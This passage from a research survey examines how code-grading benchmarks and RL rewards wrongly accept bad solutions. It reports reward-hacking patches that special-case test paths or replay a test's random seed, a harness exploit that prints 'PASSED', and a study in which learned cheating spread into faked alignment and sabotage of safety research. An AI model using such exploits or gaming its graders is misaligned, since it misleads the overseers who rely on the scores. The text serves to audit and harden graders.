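Rajan left out patches that matched the reference fix and checked 873 of the others, one per task, by running each patch and the reference on the same inputs. On some input, 530 behaved differently from the reference, and 169 did so on a case that the task description mentions. Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed the 169 and judged 60 of them (6.9% of the 873) to be wrong fixes. It judged 91 harmless, for example because only the order of the output had changed, and could not decide on 18.

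One wrong fix added a special case for the exact path the test checks. Another detected the test's random number generator and returned answers from a prepared table. Others look more like ordinary mistakes, such as one that removed a login service's requirement for a secure connection.

The same method applied to training data from R2E-Gym, a similar collection, found 26 wrong fixes among 485 patches (5.4%). One of the wrong fixes set a cookie for every subdomain of a website, which the task was to prevent.

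No person labelled these patches. A second model, which couldn't see the first one's verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 SWE-smith patches the first had marked as wrong, but marked 32 others as wrong too. The rate is 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if one is enough. The 12 projects in the SWE-smith sample weren't chosen at random.

Rajan didn't measure whether these patches made the trained model worse. An experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe suggests that even a few bad examples can matter. Researchers trained six models on example solutions, of which 1.2% contained cheating, and then used reinforcement learning. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. Two of eight models that hadn't seen the examples also learned to cheat, but their performance only levelled off. However, most of the wrong fixes in SWE-smith's data may be honest mistakes,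 which could affect a model differently from cheating.

Removing wrong fixes from existing data is easier than repairing a policy trained on them. For 290 of 324 wrong fixes in SWE-smith's data, Rajan's system produced a test that the reference fix passes and the wrong fix fails. Anyone who reuses the data can run such tests as an extra filter.

### When learned cheating spreads

A model that learns to cheat on coding tasks may also start to behave badly elsewhere. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks whose graders had exploitable gaps. The model learned to cheat. In separate tests, it also pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage safety research, although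 none of the training tasks had rewarded those behaviors.

This makes a grader's false acceptances a safety problem as well as a measurement problem. But not every false reward is likely to cause wider misbehaviour. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour mostly disappeared. The effect therefore seems to depend on how the model interprets its behaviour. Zhang points out that wrong MBPP programs read as honest attempts rather than cheating. Rewarding the patch with the prepared table of answers is more worrying than rewarding one that overlooks a rare input.

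### Over-optimising a reward model

Researchers knew before these studies that too much training against an imperfect reward can make a policy worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then trained policies against the smaller models. At first, both the small and large models' scores rose. Past some point, the small model's score kept rising while the large model's fell. Training past this point is called *over-optimisation*.

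Language-model judges can produce the same pattern. Plesner and colleagues replaced the MBPP tests with a judge that had to predict whether each test would pass. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the validation score, measured by running the tests, peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the reward from the judge kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 87.1% and stayed near that level. Each figure comes from a single run.

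Evidence collected by Gupta and Joshi suggests that a reward model's score on a benchmark such as RewardBench is only a rough guide to whether it will avoid over-optimisation. In one study, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the policy worse than when it started, and those with 92% or more improved it. But small differences in accuracy are of little use for predicting training results, and even large ones can bring little improvement. An answer checker called xVerify is far more accurate than Math-Verify, yet using it as the reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points. A judge that worked through checklists scored lower on RewardBench than specialised reward models but trained better policies.

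A benchmark measures accuracy on a fixed set of answers, but a policy in training soon produces answers unlike those in the set. One reward model resisted a direct attempt to find inputs that would fool it, yet a policy trained against it still learned to exploit it. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) cites a related argument that a reward model good at choosing the best of several finished code patches may still be a poor training reward. A training reward must also reliably separate good patches from bad ones and give scores that match the probability that a patch is correct.

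A good training result doesn't prove that the grader was sound. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. The Qwen model may have seen the test problems before, since it could complete more than half of them when shown only the first 60% of each. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Judging a grader by its training results is safer with several model families and test problems newer than the models.

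### Rechecking on the policy's current outputs

Training reward alone can't reveal false acceptances. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for graders that never reject a correct answer. Two cases could have the same policy and the same grader verdicts, even though every accepted answer is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. Training would produce the same rewards, updates and logs in both, so no monitor that uses only this record could distinguish them. Detecting false acceptances therefore requires outside information about correctness, such as stronger tests or human labels.

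To recheck the grader during training, the developer repeats the comparison with held-out labels and the search for exploits on the policy's current outputs. The labels must come from a source the reward doesn't use, and the search can start with any phrase or format that has suddenly become common. If the grader has become much less accurate, the developer should pause training to repair it.

Even a small sample of accepted outputs can reveal that the reward is rising without the policy improving. If the grader rejects few correct answers, the share of all outputs that are correct is roughly the training reward times the share of accepted outputs that are correct. Suppose the reward starts at 50% and 90% of accepted outputs are correct, so the policy is right about 45% of the time. Later the reward reaches 80%, but only 55% of accepted outputs are correct, so the policy is slightly worse,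 at 44%. Labelling 50 accepted outputs at each stage would be enough to detect the drop from 90% to 55%.

The first recheck should come early, because in the arithmetic experiments the false acceptance rate reached nearly 100% within 50 steps. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. This is a sensible minimum, but it would reveal such a failure only after the run had finished.

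Training outputs can also reveal grader errors that an earlier check missed. In Zhang's experiment, they revealed false acceptances on 74 tasks where the first check had found none. The tests were the same, but the original sample of 16 programs per task had been too small to include the incorrect programs that the tests accepted.

There is still little direct evidence on how error rates change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that works without reference answers, whose specificity fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the models it graded became stronger, but that study compared different models rather than following one through training. In another study, a weak judge scored medical answers against rubrics during training. Among the criteria it newly credited, the share credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%, while a strong judge showed no such trend.

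A trusted but expensive grader can also supply some of the rewards. In the arithmetic experiments, with an accurate grader on one step in ten, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept its rewarded habit, but it learned to combine the habit with correct answers.

A repaired grader needs to be checked again. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that its developers retrained on the strings that had fooled it. Retraining cut the average number of false acceptances in a training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all the collapses that false acceptances had caused. A new search still found strings that the repaired judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

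The source of the new labels can itself be fooled. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, policies trained against a reasoning judge learned to write answers that also got high scores from the stronger judge used to check them. If a language model does the rechecking, people should still read some of the outputs it approves.

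## Comparing what the four checks catch and miss

The most direct comparison between two of the checks comes from Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark in which agents do scientific computing and programs grade their results, such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps. Rajan attacked these graders and also tested them on planted faults.

The attacker was the coding tool Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5. It had an hour per task to try to get full marks without doing the work. Its instructions were to work out what the grader checks, build an imitation grader and try at least three kinds of attack, without reading the tests or tampering with the grading. It failed on all 61 tasks that ran to completion.

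To plant faults, Rajan corrupted the correct outputs of 40 tasks using fixed rules, such as scaling the numbers, adding noise, shuffling rows or cutting off the end. This produced 780 mutants without using a language model. Five of the 40 graders accepted clearly wrong outputs.

### Why the attack and the mutants found different faults

One of the five tasks requires tables that include the locations of optimum points. Its grader checks only the number of rows in each table and the smallest value. A mutant with every location replaced by "not a number" therefore got full marks.

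An attacker would still need to find the right smallest value, which presumably takes most of the effort. An agent that has found it probably knows the location too, so leaving the location out saves no effort. Mutation starts from the right answer and damages one part at a time, which quickly shows that the grader never checks the locations.

The other four graders were too tolerant. One accepted a map with every value 34% too high. An attacker who has no map would gain little from that tolerance, but it would hide an honest agent's mistake. To repair this grader, an expert must decide how much error to allow from a sound method. Rajan repaired the remaining four graders, including the one that ignored locations.

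Attacks can also find faults that mutation misses. In a separate test, an attacker that could read the graders' code beat one of 67 Terminal-Bench-Science tasks. The task was to decode data stored in DNA, and the grader generated its secret message from a fixed random seed. The attacker used the seed to regenerate the message without decoding anything. Its output was correct, so no mutant of the output could have revealed the problem.

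The samples are small. The attacker succeeded on none of 61 tasks, but its true success rate could be as high as about 5%. Five of 40 graders were loose, but the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 27%. The comparison also favours mutation, which had the correct outputs to work from. Even so, the attacker's runs finished on four of the five tasks with loose graders and the attack failed each time, so a failed attack doesn't show that a grader is precise.

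### What 404 hours of repair left behind

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) shows that a large repair can improve one error rate much more than the other. The team repaired 391 of the benchmark's 731 tasks and discarded 89, with 23 engineers spending 404 hours on the review. Rajan's attacker still beat between 23% and 58% of the tasks sampled afterwards, depending on how many of the unsettled patches were wrong.

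The table counts each task once, under its main defect.

| Defect | Repaired | Discarded | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading setup or environment | 228 | 19 | rejects correct patches |
| Tests require something the instructions omit | 119 | 22 | rejects correct patches |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | rejects correct patches |
| Instructions give away part of the solution | 18 | 4 | makes the task too easy |
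| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 | accepts wrong patches |
| Other | 15 | 6 | varies |

The first three rows account for 403 of the 480 tasks (84%). Only 34 tasks are there because their tests check too little.

The team's methods help to explain this. The reference patch passes on all 642 remaining tasks. When strong agents failed a task, a language model examined whether the agent or the task was at fault. After revising an instruction, the team had a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference, write a solution from the new text, and kept the revision only if that solution passed. This last check is an excellent test for over-strict graders, but all three methods test for false rejections. The only known-bad answer the team reports running on every task is an empty patch.

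The team looked for weak tests, largely by having a language model compare each task's tests with its reference patch without running any code. In one task about a cache, the tests covered only error handling, so a cache that never stored or found anything would pass. The engineers discarded tasks like this instead of writing new tests. This avoids creating new over-strict tests, but it does nothing about weak tests that the review missed. In one of Rajan's exploits, a security option that should reject untrusted arguments rejects only the two that the tests try.

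Dan and colleagues dealt more thoroughly with attacks on the harness. Under the old setup, an agent could get full marks without changing any source code by replacing Python with a script that prints "PASSED". The new setup applies the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the project before grading, which blocks that attack on every task at once, whereas weak tests have to be repaired separately for each task.

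Terminal-Bench 2.1 has a similar gap. Rajan replayed 142 passing runs from the previous version's leaderboard and judged four of them wrong. Version 2.1 fixes none of the four. In one, a program that draws random samples gives wrong results for skewed distributions, but the tests use only a symmetrical one.

On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Claude Opus 5 passes 99.4% of tasks and fails four. False rejections can therefore lower its score by at most 0.6 percentage points. False acceptances could be raising the score by much more, so further checking should focus on the passes.

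### Eight defects and four checks

The table shows how well each check detects eight kinds of defect. "Catches" means that the check normally reveals the defect when done well, and "sometimes" means that whether it reveals the defect depends on the examples used.

| Defect | Reference and empty attempt | Planted faults | Search for exploits | Held-out human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken environment | Catches: the reference fails | Misses: every mutant fails anyway | Misses: nothing passes | Sometimes: good outputs fail |
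| Wrong reference | Sometimes: only if the tests disagree with it | Misses: mutants copy the mistake | Misses: treats the reference as correct | Catches: experts judge the task afresh |
| Over-strict test | Misses: the reference meets hidden demands | Sometimes: harmless edits can reveal it | Misses: looks only for passes | Catches: people approve rejected outputs |
| Low coverage | Misses: one test can reject an empty attempt | Catches: mutants survive | Sometimes: if skipping work is a shortcut | Sometimes: people overlook missing work |
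| Loose tolerance | Misses: the reference is exact | Catches: altered values pass | Sometimes: rarely a useful shortcut | Sometimes: needs an error of that size |
| Exploitable harness | Misses: neither run attacks it | Misses: faults stay in the answer | Catches: if the attacker is strong enough | Sometimes: only if a model has cheated |
| Misleading task | Misses: the author knew what was meant | Misses: follows the author's reading | Misses: ignores what was meant | Catches: readers reach other verdicts |
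| Shifted inputs | Misses: the reference stays the same | Misses: mutants stay near the reference | Sometimes: if repeated with newer models | Catches: if the sample is recent |

These ratings are judgments based on the evidence in this and earlier sections, and some depend on how the tester does the check. For example, human labels catch a wrong reference only if the labellers judge outputs against the task rather than just the reference.

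The first three checks usually treat the reference as correct, so a mistake in it can affect all three. The table lists no misses for human labels, but they are a poor substitute for the other checks. A fault that affects 1% of outputs will appear about three times in a sample of 300, and a fault that current models don't trigger won't appear at all. Planted faults and attacks can reveal that second kind of fault before a later model triggers it.

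"Shifted inputs" means that the grader now faces outputs unlike those used to check it. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) warns that weaknesses that made no difference when a benchmark was new can become exploitable as agents improve. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, the best pass rate more than tripled in eight months, according to OpenAI's figures, so outputs labeled at the start of that period would be a very different mix from those at the end.

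All four checks can also miss a time limit that is too short. A reference script contains a finished solution, so it may run in seconds on a task where an agent needs an hour to work out the solution. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 had run out of time. When they extended the limit, a 20-point gap between two harnesses running the same model, GPT-5.4, disappeared. Whether those timeouts were false rejections depends on whether the benchmark is meant to measure speed.

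### What each check costs

Few papers publish their costs, and the figures cover different work.

| Work | Published cost | Not included |
|---|---|---|
| Running the reference and an empty attempt | two runs per task, with no price given | finding out why a run failed |
| Planting faults and strengthening tests with SWE-ABS | $2.50 and 18.5 minutes per task | inspecting all 500 tasks by hand |
| Attacking 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks and comparing the results with the reference | $14.36, or about 29 cents per task | computing time |
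| Reviewing SWE-Bench Pro tasks | 404 hours, or about two per flagged task | the automated audits |

The SWE-ABS figure includes writing new tests, so it doesn't show that planting faults alone is more expensive than attacking the grader. Rajan's rule-based mutants for Terminal-Bench-Science needed no language model, so they took only computing time.

The price per task can also be misleading. Yu and colleagues report that the earlier system UTBoost cost only $1.60 per task, but it strengthened so few tasks that each success cost $80. For SWE-ABS, each success cost $4.98.

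Human time is usually the largest expense. At an assumed $50 an hour, the 404 hours spent reviewing tasks and repairs on SWE-Bench Pro would cost about $20,000, compared with $1,250 for running SWE-ABS on all of SWE-bench Verified. Labelling outputs is different work, so the $20,000 is only a rough guide to its cost. OpenAI used 93 professional developers to select the tasks for SWE-bench Verified, according to *UTBoost* (Yu et al.).

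It makes sense to start with the reference and the empty attempt, then test rule-based faults, then search for exploits, and finally compare the grader with human labels. A mutation score is meaningless until the reference passes, and an attacker shouldn't use its attempts on gaps that a simple script can find. Each repair changes the grader's error rates, so it is best to measure them against human labels after the obvious repairs.

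### One grader through all four checks

Suppose a company builds 200 tasks in which an agent reads a folder of invoices and writes a table showing what each customer owes, in which currency and by when. The grader compares the agent's table with a reference table, checking the customers' names and accepting any amount within 5% of the reference.

The company first tries the reference and an empty table on each task. The reference fails on eight tasks because the container lacks a software package, so the company installs it. On another five tasks nobody owes anything, so the empty table gets full marks. Changing the comparison can't fix this, because a careful agent and an idle one leave the same table. The company could add an unpaid invoice to each folder, but it has plenty of other tasks, so it discards these five.

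Next, a script makes ten faulty copies of each of the 195 remaining references, for a total of 1,950 mutants. The grader rejects 1,170 of them (60%). Most of the mutants it accepts have a wrong due date, which the grader doesn't check, or an amount that is wrong by less than 5%. The company changes the grader to check dates and require every amount to be correct to the cent. It then tests the grader on new faults made by different rules, and the grader rejects 98%.

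In the third check, a language model tries to pass without reading the invoices. It finds the reference table in its own container and passes all 195 tasks by copying it. Planted faults couldn't have revealed this exploit, because the copied table is correct. The company moves the grader and the reference to a separate container. A model from another developer then makes one attempt at each task and finds no exploit. By the 3/*n* rule, that model would probably succeed on fewer than about 1.5% of similar tasks.

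Finally, accountants label 300 outputs from current models without seeing the grader's verdicts. They judge 200 good and 100 bad. The grader rejects 40 of the good ones, 34 of them because they differ from the reference by one cent. The reference rounds the tax once on the total, whereas those agents rounded it on each line, and the task doesn't say which to do. The earlier repair caused this fault by removing the tolerance. The planted faults couldn't reveal it because the script made them all from the reference, and the attackers missed it because they were looking only for ways to pass.

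The company adds the rounding rule to the task. Existing outputs can't show whether agents follow the new instruction, so it collects and labels another 300. This time the grader accepts 194 of 200 good outputs and 5 of 100 bad ones, for a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 95%. The five bad outputs it accepts all give the right amount in the wrong currency. The grader ignores the currency column, which went unnoticed because nobody had planted a currency fault.

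The company can repair this fault too, but it would then need more labels to measure the result. If it has no time for that, it can restrict the grader to tasks with a single currency. The grader made no false acceptances on those tasks, but this result slightly overstates its reliability because the company chose the restriction after seeing where the errors were.

In general, a grader is worth repairing if someone can explain the fault and state the right rule. If it fails only on a recognisable kind of output, it may be enough to have people grade those outputs and use the grader for the rest. It is better to discard a task if good and bad attempts leave the same evidence, or if experts still disagree about the right verdict after someone has clarified the task.

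### Fresh examples and independent checkers

After each repair, the company used new faults, a new attacker or new labels. The old ones could show whether the repair had worked on known cases but could no longer give a fair error rate. Most of GateTruth's testbenches still miss the required score after tuning, so a repair may achieve little.

Zeng and colleagues avoided this problem by hardening graders with weaker models and testing them with stronger ones. Claude Opus 5 could initially exploit 295 tasks across three benchmarks without hints, and after the hardening it still exploited 94 of them (32%) at least once in three attempts. A final test with the weaker model would have missed many of these, since hardening normally continued until that model found no more exploits or the rounds ran out.

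Even a new attacker tests the grader only under particular conditions. After the repairs on KernelBench, none of Opus 5's attacks succeeded without hints, but 81.1% succeeded when the model could read the grader's code.

Audits also need to be checked against independent evidence. Buchanan and colleagues compared their automated audit with the final list of repairs in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Their figures imply that the audit flagged 20 of the 28 repaired tasks and 15 others. But the team had used the audit to help decide which tasks to repair, so the comparison may overstate the audit's accuracy. It also doesn't count defects that both the audit and the team missed.

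Agreement between two models doesn't prove that their labels are correct either. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 usually assigned the same defect category to a task, with a kappa of 0.80 over 89 tasks. Buchanan and colleagues point out that this measures consistency, and both models could be wrong in the same way.

The risk is probably greater when most of the checking relies on one model family. Rajan used Claude models to attack tasks, write tests and judge the results. In the check of SWE-smith's training data, a third reviewer examined 40 disputed patches and agreed with the first on 90% of them and with the second on 88%. But all three reviewers were Claude models, and two were the same model. Zeng and colleagues used attackers from three developers, but GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether each attack counted as cheating, and related GPT models had done the hardening. If those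 GPT models make the same mistakes about what counts as cheating, adding more attackers won't reveal those mistakes.

Using another developer's model is an easy precaution. Evidence that doesn't depend on a model's judgment is better, such as running a patch, planting faults by fixed rules or asking an engineer who hasn't seen the reference to solve the task. Even then, someone has to check what the evidence covers. For example, if a model chooses the test inputs, running the code shows what happens on those inputs but not whether they are the right ones.

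### Fixed thresholds and decisions by use

A fixed threshold, such as Bhadra's 95% floor for hardware testbenches, keeps developers from lowering the standard to admit a grader they like, as long as they set it before they see the results. It also lets outsiders apply the same standard to every benchmark.

Catching 95% of one set of mutants may be easier than catching 80% of another. A threshold for mutants caught also doesn't measure false rejections, and people who have to meet it may raise the score more than they improve the grader.

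A threshold based on human labels avoids some of these problems, but the sample has to be large enough. The invoice grader accepted 5 of 100 bad outputs, so its measured specificity is 95%, but its true false acceptance rate could be as high as about 10%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, the company would need to test about 60 bad outputs if the grader made no errors, or about 210 if it made five.

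A bigger objection is that a grader can be good enough for one use and poor for another. The invoice grader's Youden's index is 0.92, so a true gap of 10 points between two models would appear as about 9 points. That is accurate enough for a leaderboard if the grader's error rates are similar for both models.

If the company uses the same grader to select training examples from a weak model that is right only 10% of the time, the grader accepts 97 good tables and 45 bad ones out of 1,000 attempts, so 32% of the selected examples are wrong. With a model that is right 80% of the time, only 1.3% are wrong, because bad outputs are much rarer. The same effect makes most of a safety classifier's blocks wrong when harmful requests are rare.

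This grader would be risky as a training reward even with the stronger model, because all five known false acceptances come from one mistake that a policy could repeat. Five unrelated errors would be less worrying, although the specificity would be the same. The company should repair the currency check before training.

Developers should use fixed rules only where a failure has no good excuse. The grader must pass the reference, fail an empty attempt unless doing nothing is correct, and reject every confirmed exploit. Dan and colleagues applied the first two rules to all 642 tasks. For everything else, developers should publish sensitivity and specificity separately, with the number of examples behind each, and say where the errors occurred. Other users can then decide whether 194 of 200 and 95 of 100 are good enough, or whether the currency errors rule the grader out.
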